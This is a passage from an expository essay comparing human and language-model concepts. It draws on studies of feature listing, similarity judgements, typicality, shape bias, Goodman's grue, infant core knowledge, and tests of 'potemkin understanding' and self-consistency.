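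Some of the gap may come from how the researchers sorted the answers. People often disagree about which category an answer belongs in, and the coders who classified the models' answers were different from those who classified the human ones. The human ceiling doesn't include this disagreement, so it may be too high a standard. But when two of the researchers re-sorted three models' answers by hand, the share in each category changed by only about two percentage points, far too little to explain why people mention internal states more than twice as often as these models do.

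The leading models in this experiment were current in early 2026, and their developers have since replaced them. It is unclear whether the replacements do better, but the larger models tested had no consistent advantage over the smaller ones. Qwen3 8B, a small model, scored 0.37, while the newest and largest models tested scored 0.30 or less.

When Chlapanis and colleagues asked the same 21 models for ratings instead, the results were very different. The models rated 751 nouns on 14 features, such as colour, emotion and morality, and the best one reached an average correlation of 0.76 with people, against a ceiling of about 0.87. Larger models did better. The results also update the findings from the 2023 models. The leading models now score between 0.84 and 0.89 on sensory features but are still erratic on movement. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, scored 0.88 on the senses and 0.12 on movement.

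### Human-like structure from text

Other researchers have found much closer matches. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, studied models trained only to predict text, without fine-tuning. They gave a model a description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and had it predict the word. They used the model's internal representation of the description, rather than of the word, as its representation of the concept. This avoids the ambiguity of words such as "bat".

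The researchers' main model, Llama 3 70B, named about 80 per cent of the objects correctly after seeing one example of the task and 89 per cent after seeing 24. By then, the similarities between its representations hardly depended on which examples it had seen. These similarities also resembled human ones. The researchers used them to sort objects into human categories, such as animals and food, with 91 per cent accuracy. They also predicted how people rank things on a scale, such as animals by speed, with correlations above 0.5 for 48 of the 52 scales they tried.

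A harder test used human judgements of which of three pictured objects is the odd one out. The model's representations matched people's choices 52.4 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 33.3 per cent, and disagreement between people limits any method to about 67.7 per cent, so the model got a little over halfway between the two. It did worst when people had chosen by colour or texture.

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, had models make such judgements. GPT-3.5 read descriptions of objects and an early version of Gemini saw pictures. Each judged about 4.7 million triplets drawn from 1,854 objects, as people had done in earlier research. The researchers then looked for dimensions that would predict each model's choices. They kept 66 to match the number found for people, so the equal number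 isn't a finding. But many of the dimensions were similar, and people and both models all had ones for animals, food, technology and transport.

People and the models differed mostly in the dimensions that describe how things look. Only people had dimensions for white, red, black, tubular and spherical, among others. The models had narrower categories that people lacked, such as vegetables, headwear and livestock. Gemini had seen the pictures, so lack of visual input can't explain why it had no dimension for red. It may have recognised the objects and then compared them by kind.

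Both groups also found that the models' representations correspond to brain activity in people looking at pictures. *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* describes similar evidence from language-model embeddings of picture captions. But Ningyu Xu and colleagues found that in brain areas that handle the early stages of vision, dimensions derived from human similarity judgements predicted activity better than the model did.

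A good overall match can also depend a lot on one broad distinction, such as that between concrete words like "table" and abstract ones like "justice". People recognise concrete words faster and remember them better, which psychologists call the concreteness effect. Iaia, Choksi and colleagues (2025), in *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models*, looked for a counterpart in comparisons between people and models. They had 40 people pick the odd one out in all 9,880 triplets of 40 German nouns, and compared the resulting similarities with the embeddings of five older models. Removing the information about concreteness from the embeddings reduced the match with people by an average of 20.6 per cent. Removing word length, frequency or spelling similarity had much less effect.

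So about a fifth of the match depended on the difference between concrete and abstract words. That share may be smaller for more typical sets of words, because Iaia and colleagues chose nouns that varied widely in concreteness but were otherwise similar. Qihui Xu and colleagues found almost the same pattern in their own results after controlling for concreteness. The two findings are compatible, because concreteness can raise a model's overall match with people without explaining why the model does worse on movement than on pleasantness.

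### Why the studies disagree

The favourable studies mostly used concrete objects, while *The Grounding Gap* is mainly about abstract words. This can't fully explain their different results, because the models also fell well short of people when giving clues for concrete words.

The task seems to matter more. For the 93 abstract words used in both the rating task and the first listing task, the models averaged 78 per cent of the human ceiling in rating and 32 per cent in listing. Chlapanis and colleagues infer that models have much of the relevant information but don't use it as people do when they answer freely. They also looked inside two small Gemma models and found features whose activity followed human ratings of emotion, social content and the senses. Strengthening the social feature in one of the models made it list more social properties. Ningyu Xu and colleagues similarly warn that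 models may not draw on their human-like representations when they generate ordinary text.

*Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2023) compares how people and early language models organise the same 30 items, using the features they listed for each item and their judgements of which of two words was closer in meaning to a third. The different tasks gave much the same picture of people's concepts, but less consistent pictures of a model's. Du and colleagues found a similar inconsistency in a more recent model, Qwen2-VL. Its odd-one-out choices gave a correlation of 0.70 with human similarities, while its embeddings gave 0.42. If a model's apparent concepts vary this much with the method, a close match with people on one task is weak evidence of a match on another.

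The findings are more consistent about where the differences lie. Even the favourable studies found gaps in colour, texture and shape, and the others found them in movement and inner feelings. Grounded cognition would predict these gaps, because people learn about all of these things through their bodies. But the amodal view could also explain them if text leaves out information or models use it differently.

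How much associations reveal about a concept is also debatable. For "justice", a judge might list "court" and "evidence" and a child might list "sharing" and "feeling angry", but we wouldn't usually conclude that they are talking about different things. Their lists do suggest that they might consider different things first when deciding whether something is unjust. A model that lists legal vocabulary might still reach the same verdicts as people who think first of how it feels to be cheated, at least in familiar cases, but none of these experiments tested models on unfamiliar ones.

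## How innate structure and learning history shape concepts

Two learners with the same senses and the same examples can end up with different concepts. Examples alone never determine how to treat new cases, so every learner must also rely on its innate structure or what it learned earlier.

### Green emeralds and grue emeralds

The University of Notre Dame's *Goodman’s new riddle of induction* defines Goodman's invented word "grue" to mean either green and observed before now, or blue and not observed before now.

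Suppose jewellers have examined 1,000 emeralds and found them all green. Call something "grue" if it is green and has already been observed, or blue and has not yet been observed. All 1,000 emeralds are then both green and grue, so they fit the generalisation that all emeralds are green and the generalisation that all emeralds are grue. But the first generalisation predicts that an emerald still in the ground is green, while the second predicts that it is blue.

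Goodman argued that we can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions time. He defined "bleen" as the reverse, blue if observed before now and green if not. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if observed before now, and otherwise bleen", so to them "green" would be the word whose definition mentions time.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) concludes that learning from examples requires distinguishing predicates we can extend to new cases from those we can't. Goodman thought the distinction came from history, since people have often used "green" in successful predictions but have never used "grue". Quine thought we are born finding some things more alike than others. Goodman's answer can't explain how a child makes its first generalisation, and Quine's doesn't explain how people later acquire concepts like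 *mass* or *inflation*, which are very different from anything innate. Both innate structure and history therefore probably matter.

An inductive bias is a preference for some generalisations over others that fit the same data, and every learner needs one. Suppose things differ only in whether they are round, smooth and heavy. That makes 8 kinds of thing and 256 possible concepts, one for each way of choosing which kinds to include. A learner who finds out whether a new word applies to each of five kinds can narrow the 256 concepts down to 8. But four of those 8 include any given one of the remaining kinds and four exclude it, so a learner with no preference among them could only guess whether the word applies to that kind.

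### What infants start with

Elizabeth Spelke, Susan Carey and other psychologists think that infants start with core knowledge, a small set of innate systems for representing objects, agents, number and space. Infants can't answer questions, so researchers show them events and measure how long they look, assuming that infants look longer at what they don't expect.

In a 1985 experiment, five-month-olds watched a screen swing up and back like a drawbridge, hiding a box behind it. They looked longer when the screen seemed to pass through the space where the box had been than when it stopped at the box, which suggests they expected the hidden box to still be there and to be solid. After infants of about six months watch a hand reach repeatedly for one of two toys, they look longer when it reaches for the other toy than when it reaches for the same toy in a new place. At that age they can also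 distinguish 8 dots from 16, but not 8 from 12. Disoriented toddlers in a rectangular room use the room's shape to search for a hidden toy, and often ignore a coloured wall that would help them narrow the search.

Empiricists reply that infants could have learned much of this in their first few months. When a rod moves behind a block that hides its middle, four-month-olds seem to see one rod, but newborns seem to see two pieces. Experience also changes how infants see agents. Three-month-olds can't usually pick things up, but in one study researchers gave them Velcro mittens that stuck to toys. After using the mittens for a few minutes, the infants treated another person's reach as aimed at a particular toy, but infants without this practice did not. Critics also point out that infants may look longer at an event for simpler reasons, such as the amount of movement in it.

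These replies are more convincing for some of the systems than for others. Newborns a few days old can match the number of sounds they hear to the number of shapes they see, if the numbers are far enough apart. Chicks raised only in round enclosures can find their way by the shape of a rectangular one. Learning probably doesn't explain either result.

Carey doesn't think core knowledge is enough for adult concepts. Many children of about two and a half can recite the numbers up to ten, but if someone asks them for two toys, they grab a handful. Over many months, they usually learn what "one" means, then "two", then "three", before they understand how counting works. So even people can use number words fluently well before they have the concepts.

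### Shape and texture

A two-year-old who learns that a wooden U-shaped object is called a "dax" will usually apply the word to other things of that shape, whatever they are made of. This tendency, called the shape bias, helps children learn early nouns efficiently, because things with the same name, such as cups or spoons, mostly have a similar shape.

Children seem to learn at least part of this bias. In a 2002 study, Linda Smith and colleagues spent seven weeks teaching 17-month-olds names for four kinds of object, each with its own shape. Afterwards, when the children heard a new name for an object, they applied it to other objects of the same shape, which children that age don't usually do. They also learned object names outside the laboratory faster than children without the training. Earlier learning can therefore produce a bias that helps with later learning.

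Image classifiers used to have the opposite bias. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. When people named either the shape or the texture, they chose the shape 96 per cent of the time. A standard network trained on ImageNet photographs did so only 22 per cent of the time. Like the two pebble-sorters who gave different weights to shape and texture, people and the network agreed about most ordinary photographs, because cats usually have both the shape and the fur of a cat.

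The network's design didn't force it to rely on texture. When the researchers repainted the training photographs in the styles of various paintings, so that texture no longer helped to identify objects, the same kind of network chose shape 81 per cent of the time. Later models became more like people in this respect without such training. A very large Google model chose shape 87 per cent of the time in 2023, and an image generator used as a classifier soon afterwards did so 99 per cent of the time. The original result therefore doesn't describe the best recent models well.

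### Robins, penguins and compression

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) examines whether language models group things as people do. The researchers combined 1,049 items in 34 categories from three studies from the 1970s, two of them by Rosch, in which people had rated how typical items are of their categories. They then used k-means to cluster the embeddings of these items from more than 40 language models. K-means looks for clusters whose members lie as close as possible to their average position.

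The clusters broadly matched the human categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the models typically reached about 0.55 at their best layer. Size didn't explain the differences between models, since BERT-large, a 2018 model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60. In one model tracked through training, most of the match appeared in the first 100,000 of 557,000 steps.

The models did much worse on typicality. If a model organised birds as people do, its embedding of "robin" would be closer to "bird" than its embedding of "penguin" is. For most models, closeness to the category name correlated below 0.2 with human typicality ratings.

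Shani and colleagues also asked how efficient the categories are. A few broad categories are cheap to store but lose detail, while many narrow ones preserve detail at a higher cost. They scored a set of categories $C$ for items $X$ by

$$\mathcal{L}=I(X;C)+\beta\,\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{c\in C}\sum_{i\in c}\lVert e_i-\bar e_c\rVert^2$$

The term $I(X;C)$ is complexity, or how many bits of information an item's category gives about which item it is. With eight items in two categories of four, knowing the category halves the possibilities, so it gives 1 bit. The rest of the formula is distortion, the average squared distance between an item's embedding $e_i$ and the average embedding $\bar e_c$ of its category. The constant $\beta$ sets how much distortion matters, and the researchers set it to 1.

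A lower score means a more efficient set of categories, and the models' clusters scored lower than the human categories for every number of clusters the researchers tried. The researchers conclude that language models compress aggressively, while people keep categories that are statistically inefficient but useful for flexible reasoning.

### Whether human categories are inefficient

The scoring method may have favoured the models. The human data contain typicality ratings but no embeddings, so the researchers presumably had to calculate the distortion of human categories from a model's embeddings of the items. K-means chooses clusters to make distortion small in those same embeddings, while the human categories were formed without reference to them.

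Suppose a model places four animals on a line, with robin at 0, penguin at 6, salmon at 8 and trout at 10.

| Categories | Complexity | Distortion | $\mathcal{L}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds and fish: robin, penguin / salmon, trout | 1.00 | 5.00 | 6.00 |
| K-means: robin / penguin, salmon, trout | 0.81 | 2.00 | 2.81 |

The k-means clusters score better because they group the penguin with the fish. This shows where the model placed the penguin, but not whether people's categories fit the similarities that people see.

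When researchers measure similarity by human judgements, human categories look efficient. In *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding*, Zaslavsky, Regier and colleagues (2019) studied the names that Dutch and French speakers give to 192 household containers. They estimated how similar the containers were from how 65 Dutch speakers had sorted pictures of them into piles, then compared each language with the best possible trade-off between complexity and accuracy. The shortfall was 0.16 for Dutch and 0.18 for French. When they shuffled which containers the names applied to, the shortfall averaged about 0.3, and none of the 10,000 shuffled versions of either language did as well as the real one. Dutch words may have influenced how the speakers sorted the pictures, but this wouldn't easily explain why French did almost as well.

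So the evidence that people compress less than models is weak. How efficient a compression is also depends on what information the system needs to keep. *Learning Is Forgetting; LLM Training as Lossy Compression* finds that pretraining brings models close to the best possible compression for predicting text, which is a different goal from choosing a name that lets a listener pick out a jar.

The finding about typicality is better supported, at least for embeddings of single words. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, used the same human data and again found a poor match, mainly in a very small model. They also tried a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a short list of active features, many of which people can interpret. These features matched human typicality no better. Describing a noun more specifically could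 also switch off features that had been active for the noun alone, even though a yellow shovel, for example, is as much a shovel as any other.

But models can give much more human-like typicality ratings when asked for them. *Cross-Language Typicality Effects in a Multilingual Large Language Model* (Gupta, Haarer and colleagues) reports that GPT-4o-mini's ratings had an average correlation of 0.69 with data from English speakers and 0.74 with data from French speakers. The model did worse in German and Spanish, and its correlation was only 0.17 in Portuguese, where the human data came from children. The English and French human data had a correlation of 0.71 with each other, though over fewer items. So typicality varies between human groups too, as we would expect if it depends partly on which birds, vegetables or jobs people come across.

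Results also depend on how researchers extract a representation. Ningyu Xu and colleagues had a model work out each concept from a description, and found that its representations had a correlation of 0.78 with human ratings of how similar pairs of words are. The correlation for an older set of word embeddings was 0.46. This is a reason not to treat the embedding of "robin" as everything a model has learned about robins, although the comparison didn't test typicality.

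### What makes a model's similarities more human

If learning history shapes concepts, some ways of building and training a model should give it more human-like concepts than others. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, compared 77 models ranging from 100 million to 42 billion parameters. They asked each model 35,000 questions about 128 objects, such as whether a lion is more similar to a banjo or a car. They used each model's answers to build a map of the objects. They rotated, shifted and rescaled this map to fit a human map as closely as possible, and measured how much of the human map it explained.

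Instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow instructions, was the best predictor of a close fit. Wider internal layers and the ability to handle longer texts also helped. Larger models and those trained on more data fitted better on average, but neither effect was significant once the researchers controlled for the other factors. The paper's abstract also lists larger attention heads (the parts of a network that relate words to one another) as a factor, but their effect disappeared in the combined analysis. Training on images didn't help and may have hurt, though few of the models were trained this way. The pattern was similar for 213 emotion words.

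Instruction tuning may do more to help models express their concepts than to change them. Studdiford and colleagues instructed models to answer with one of two names, so an untuned model could do badly because it didn't follow the instruction. The fit between a model's map and the human one also correlated with the model's score on an instruction-following test ($r=0.68$). In Chlapanis and colleagues' association task, two small models matched people slightly better without tuning. The evidence is also only correlational, because Studdiford and colleagues compared existing models and didn't train new ones that differed in one factor at a time.

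General ability didn't guarantee a close fit. GPT-5.4 matched people less well than some open models with much lower scores on standard tests.

### Training on concepts instead of single words

Zhang, Jurafsky and Shani (2026), in *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens*, changed the training itself. In ordinary pretraining, if the next word in "this sticker can be placed here" is "placed", a model gets no credit for expecting "attached" or "put". The new method gives credit for any word in a set $T^*$ of words that could replace the original in that context. For a preceding text $S$, the quantity that training reduces is

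$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{concept}}=-\log\sum_{t\in T^*}p(t\mid S)$$

Suppose a model gives "placed" a probability of 0.2, "attached" 0.2 and "put" 0.1. The ordinary loss for "placed" is $-\ln 0.2$, or 1.61. The concept loss adds the three probabilities, so it is $-\ln 0.5$, or 0.69, and it trains the model less strongly to favor "placed" over the other two.

The researchers applied this as extra training to nine models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters, using about 2 million tokens of text. The models' representations of sentences then agreed better with human judgements of which sentences are similar. Random sets of words worked less well, as did ordinary training on texts with synonyms swapped in, so extra training and more varied words don't fully explain the improvement. Scores on questions of scientific knowledge also improved, but scores on common sense didn't.

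Sets of synonyms only roughly approximate concepts. A person who places a sticker on a table hasn't necessarily attached it, so a learner that treated "place" and "attach" as equivalent would lose a distinction we make. The sets also came from the models' own predictions, or from tuned versions of the same models, so they can't reliably supply distinctions that the models lack. Still, the experiment gives causal evidence that a small change to the training objective can make a model's similarities more like ours. Giving credit for synonyms of just one word in each text had about as much effect as giving credit for synonyms of every eligible word.

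### Whether shared data can wash out different starting points

Different starting points don't have to produce different concepts. Suppose learners are choosing between two hypotheses, $A$ and $B$. Bayes' rule says how evidence should change their odds:

$$\frac{P(A\mid \text{data})}{P(B\mid \text{data})}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\times\frac{P(\text{data}\mid A)}{P(\text{data}\mid B)}$$

Suppose two learners are comparing hypotheses $A$ and $B$. One starts out 1,000 to 1 in favour of $A$, and the other 1,000 to 1 against it. If each independent observation is twice as likely under $A$ as under $B$, then 20 observations multiply the odds by $2^{20}$, or about a million. The sceptical learner now favours $A$ by about 1,000 to 1, so both learners favour the same hypothesis. But observations don't change the odds, however many there are, if both hypotheses predict them equally well, as "all emeralds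 are green" and "all emeralds are grue" do for the emeralds observed so far. Data also can't lead a learner to the right hypothesis if the learner is unable to represent it.

The Llama 3 models that Ningyu Xu and colleagues studied each trained on over 15 trillion tokens. A child who heard 10 million words a year would need about a million years to hear that much. Among the 67 models the researchers compared, the ones that were best at naming concepts from descriptions also had the most similar representations. We would expect this if enough data removes the effects of small differences between networks, but nearly all of these models had the same basic design and learned from similar text.

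Human text is also unusually good evidence about human inductive biases. People write "green" and use "grue" only when discussing philosophy, so a model can learn from us which predicates to extend to new cases without starting with our preferences. Languages may even make these preferences easier to see. *Individual Biases, Cultural Evolution, and the Statistical Nature of Language Universals* (2013) describes research in which learners with only a slight bias towards structured languages produce clearly structured ones after passing them on to one another. A model trained on a language would then learn from text in which weak human biases have been amplified.

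How a model learns something new should show whether it has adopted such a bias or only copied its results. In *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, Imel and Zaslavsky (2026) gave models random, made-up systems for naming colours and had them learn the names and pass them on over many rounds. Like people, the models gradually made the systems more efficient, although nothing in their training had directly rewarded this. But only Gemini 2.0 reproduced the range of efficient systems found in humans, while the other models settled on simple ones with little detail. Although all the models had learned from large amounts of human writing, most generalised differently from people when the words were new.

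## Which tests separate shared from apparent understanding

A test result supports the claim that a model shares our concepts only if the result would have been less likely otherwise. The likelihood ratio compares the two cases:

$$\text{likelihood ratio}=\frac{P(\text{result}\mid\text{concepts shared})}{P(\text{result}\mid\text{concepts not shared})}$$

Under Bayes' rule, we update our odds that the concepts are shared by multiplying them by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers them.

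The probabilities in this table are invented. They are based on the assumption that most systems would talk fluently whether or not they shared our concepts, but that few systems without our concepts would handle unusual cases as we do.

| Result | If shared | If not shared | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks fluently | 0.99 | 0.90 | 1.1 |
| Doesn't talk fluently | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.1 |
| Passes a test on unusual cases | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 |
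| Fails a test on unusual cases | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.22 |

Someone who starts with even odds that an AI system shares our concepts should be about 52 per cent confident after hearing it talk fluently, and about 89 per cent confident if it instead passes the test on unusual cases. On these numbers, a lack of fluency would be strong evidence against sharing, but the best current models are all fluent. Hearing more conversation adds little, because whatever makes a model fluent in one conversation will usually make it fluent in the next. If the conversations were independent, fifty of them, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.1, would have a combined ratio of over 100.

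The 0.90 is a guess, but there is good reason to make it high for language models, because training adjusts a model until it produces the text people would write and keeps any internal arrangement that achieves this. A child has heard far fewer sentences about lemons, so if the child talks about a strange new citrus fruit as we do, imitation is a less likely explanation. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) takes this point to an extreme, arguing that two speakers could produce exactly the same text even if only one speaker's words were connected to the world. If both were equally likely to produce it, the text would have a ratio of 1.

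Tests meant to require understanding can fail because statistical cues in the wording help models answer. Science News' *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* describes one in which a tree crashes through a roof, the owner has to get "it" either removed or repaired, and the model has to say what "it" is. This was supposed to take common sense, but people write about repairing roofs much more often than about repairing trees, and cues like this turned out to help.

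### How much people share

To estimate the numerator of the ratio, we need to know how often people who share a concept would pass the test. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, found that people's concepts differ more than people realise. They gave each of 1,799 Americans the name of one animal or politician and asked which of two others was more similar to it, such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. Each person answered 36 such questions twice and guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with each answer.

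People gave the same answer both times in 88 per cent of cases, so most of their answers weren't random. The researchers then grouped people who answered alike, using a statistical method that adds a group only if the better fit justifies the extra complexity. With about 100 people per word, they found 5 to 13 groups for animals and 9 to 19 for politicians. They also applied a method ecologists use to estimate how many species they have missed, and concluded that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty variants in the population. A second experiment, in which 1,000 people answered yes-or-no questions about features, found a similar number of groups. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery, but people disagreed about whether they are graceful.

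Participants typically expected about two-thirds of people to agree with them, even on answers that almost nobody else gave. Marti and colleagues also report that agreement between people averaged 50 per cent and was as low as 33 per cent for some words. These figures can't be the plain share of matching answers, because with two options that share can't fall much below 50 per cent even if everyone guesses, so the groups are better evidence of variation.

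These are differences in similarity, so they mostly concern structural match. Two people can disagree about whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin and still call all the same birds finches. People also differ in extension, mainly in borderline cases. Marti and colleagues cite a 1973 study by the linguist William Labov in which people drew the line between cups and bowls in different places and disagreed most about atypical ones. *Mind Melds* holds that sharing a language requires at least some alignment of concepts. That is probably right, but people can evidently talk easily with much less alignment than they assume.

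People's concepts differ, so it would be unfair to require a model to match people more closely than they match one another. The choice of people also matters, because a model could match one group's concept of a finch and not another's, or match the average of several groups without resembling anyone. In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) gave ten models similarity questions that people had also answered, and asked each model to answer as a range of different people. None of the models showed as much variety as real people, and fine-tuning on preferences between answers generally reduced that variety further. The models were small, with 7 billion parameters, and are now old.

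A person or model can also fail a test for reasons unrelated to the concept. Van Duijn and colleagues distinguish competence, the underlying capacity, from performance on a particular occasion. A child may fail a test about other people's beliefs because she doesn't understand the wording of the question. A model without fine-tuning may give the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one but fail to answer in the required format. Researchers also often give people instructions and practice but give models neither.

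### The same concepts in different tasks

If a person's concept of a snake guides everything they do with the word, different tasks should reveal roughly the same concept. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* tested this in 2023 with 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians. The human data came from three sources: features that Dutch-speaking Belgians had listed for each item, Americans' judgements of which of two items was closer in meaning to a third, and their ratings of how similar pairs of items were. The researchers built a map of the 30 items from each source, then measured how much of the variation in one map's distances could be explained by the distances in another.

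The features and the three-way judgements agreed best, at 96 per cent. The features and the ratings agreed at 84 per cent, and the three-way judgements and the ratings at 72 per cent. When GPT-3 did the same tasks, its features and three-way judgements agreed at 72 per cent, but its ratings accounted for less than half of the variation in either of the other maps.

Individual people may be less coherent than these results suggest. Each human map combines answers from a group, which hides the individual differences that Marti and colleagues found. Nobody checked whether one person's three maps would match. The items also fall into two very different categories, so a map could score well just by separating hammers from lizards. GPT-3's ratings also matched human ratings poorly, so the model may simply have been bad at using a seven-point scale.

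GPT-3 is now obsolete, and the newer evidence is less direct. *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (2025) still cites the 2023 result as showing that models' concepts vary with the task. Studdiford and colleagues compared many newer models with people, but used only one kind of judgement, so they couldn't test coherence. Ningyu Xu and colleagues found that Llama 3's similarities stay stable when the examples in the prompt change, but they used only one task, naming something from its description. The best recent evidence of incoherence comes from Chlapanis and colleagues, who found that models from early 2026 rate abstract words much as people do but list very different associations for them.

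Some of this variation may come from ambiguity in the questions. If we are asked whether a cat is more similar to a rat or to "meow", we could choose the rat because it is also an animal, or "meow" because we associate the sound with cats. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) gives a few examples in which people chose by association and the models chose by kind, but it only tentatively suggests that this difference is general. A system that interprets "similar" differently from one task to the next will look incoherent even if it has a single concept of a cat.

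Coherence across tasks doesn't by itself support any of the four grades of sharing, because a system could apply a very strange concept consistently. But it makes a match with people more convincing, because a structural match on one task is less likely to depend on how the researchers asked if the model's answers also agree across tasks. Incoherence suggests that the model has no single structure to compare with ours, unless individual people are just as incoherent.

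### Defining a rhyme and writing one

We usually assume that a student who can define a haiku knows what a haiku is. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, examine when this is justified. They treat an interpretation of a concept as a function $f$ that marks each relevant piece of text as valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is $f^*$, and $\mathcal{F}_h$ is the set of interpretations that people could have. A keystone is a smallest possible set of questions $S$ such that

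$$\text{if } f\in\mathcal{F}_h \text{ and } f(x)=f^*(x) \text{ for every } x\in S,\ \text{then } f=f^*$$

So nobody who misunderstands the concept can answer all the questions in $S$ correctly. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will give that wrong definition and write haikus that follow it, so one question is enough to reveal the mistake.

For people, a perfect keystone would have an infinite likelihood ratio, because the probability of passing without understanding would be zero. But this depends on which misunderstandings are possible, and a model might pass with one that no person would have, an interpretation outside $\mathcal{F}_h$. Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*, after the fake Potemkin villages. In their example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to complete a poem with a rhyme, and then recognised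 that its own words didn't rhyme.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, using a correct definition as the initial sign of understanding. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still failed 40 per cent of the time when asked to produce an example of it, and equally often when asked to edit one. They were wrong about 28 per cent of the time when judging whether something was an example. The paper reports this last rate as 0.55 because it doubles the error rate so that guessing would score 1.

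A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students often memorise definitions they can't apply, and that Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give the test to people. It also complains that doubling the scores makes them look worse, but it then halves all three rates, although the researchers had doubled only one. The lack of a human comparison is the most serious problem, because without one we can't estimate how often someone who has the concept would fail. The researchers give examples of mistakes that they think no person who understood the concept would make. This claim is convincing for rhymes, but less so for deciding whether a Reddit post shows a particular psychological bias.

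The researchers have a better reply to the worry about memorised definitions. They looked at cases where a model had both defined a concept and correctly answered several questions about examples. In those cases, models did only modestly better on ten further questions than when only a correct definition was required, so a few correct applications weren't a reliable sign of understanding either.

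People can also explain things they can't do. *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) argues that models can explain how to compare decimals without reliably comparing them, and likens the models to patients who can describe an action but can't perform it. *Avoiding Conflict* cites evidence that brain damage can impair one kind of word knowledge and spare another. So a model that fails to apply a definition may lack a skill rather than the concept. Rhyme is a good example because it depends on sound, and a model trained only on text has had no audio to learn from.

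The models in the 2025 study are all out of date, and the gap seems to be smaller in better models. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) gave 15 models 400 scenarios about human rights and scored how well they understood each situation and how well they worked out what a person in it could do. Every model did better at understanding the situation, by 24 per cent on average. The gap was 5 per cent for GPT-6.1-sol and 28 to 37 per cent for the four weakest models. In *How Far Are We?* (2026), models were also better at identifying and formulating a problem in mathematical modelling than at carrying out the later stages. Neither study asked models to define a concept and then apply it, and the later stages may be harder for anyone.

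Mancoridis and colleagues also tested whether models contradict themselves. They had each model produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then judge in a separate conversation whether it was an example. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is no better than guessing, GPT-4o scored 0.64, while the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.03 and 0.04.

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, ran a larger set of such tests on ten models and 491 concepts. Some of the results are below, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance.

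| What the model produced and then judged | Average of ten models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| A valid example | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| An invalid example | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| A list of true attributes | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| A list of true examples | 0.60 | 0.55 |

The models were still inconsistent on some simple tasks. GPT-5.2 scored only 0.13 when asked to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became correct, and then to answer it. But GPT-4o was close to perfect on several of the tests, and the earlier study had found it very incoherent. The two studies used different concepts and prompts, so one incoherence score is weak evidence about a model's concepts in general. These models also have successors now, and again nobody gave the tests to people.

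Consistency isn't enough, because a model that approves everything it wrote will be consistent about its mistakes too. In the second study, Mancoridis and Hitzig also used a list of medical mistakes confirmed by doctors, and found that more consistent models were more likely to repeat them, even after accounting for medical exam scores. The finding is tentative because the study covered only ten models, and the pattern held between models but not between concepts within a model.

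A correct definition is evidence that a model uses words as we do, but only the words in that definition. Correctly applying a word to new examples is also some evidence that the model's concept covers the same things as ours, provided the model can't handle those examples by copying what people have already written about them.

### When familiar features separate

The two pebble-sorters who gave different weights to shape and texture agreed until they met a round, rough pebble. In Geirhos and colleagues' pictures, such as the cat with an elephant's skin, people chose the shape 96 per cent of the time and the 2019 network chose it 22 per cent of the time, though the best later networks chose it more often. If our two hypotheses are that a new system chooses as people do or as the 2019 network did, one choice of shape favours the first by a likelihood ratio of 0.96 divided by 0.22, or about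 4.4. A correct answer on an ordinary photograph of a cat would have a ratio close to 1, because both people and the network would get it right.

A case that is unusual in the world may be common in text. Dolphins look like fish, so they are a good test for a child who has seen only cod and trout, but a model can answer correctly without working anything out because many books explain that dolphins are mammals. People also disagree most about atypical cases, as they did about cups and bowls, which lowers the top of the ratio. The best test cases are therefore ones nobody has written about but nearly everyone would judge the same way.

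*Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) recommends changing as little as possible between versions of a puzzle. Some changes should leave the concept intact, such as recolouring the objects in a puzzle about position, and the answer should then stay the same. Others should alter the concept, such as moving an object from inside a box to outside. The method goes wrong if colour matters to the puzzle, or if the new version also changes the number and layout of the objects, because we then can't tell which change affected the answer.

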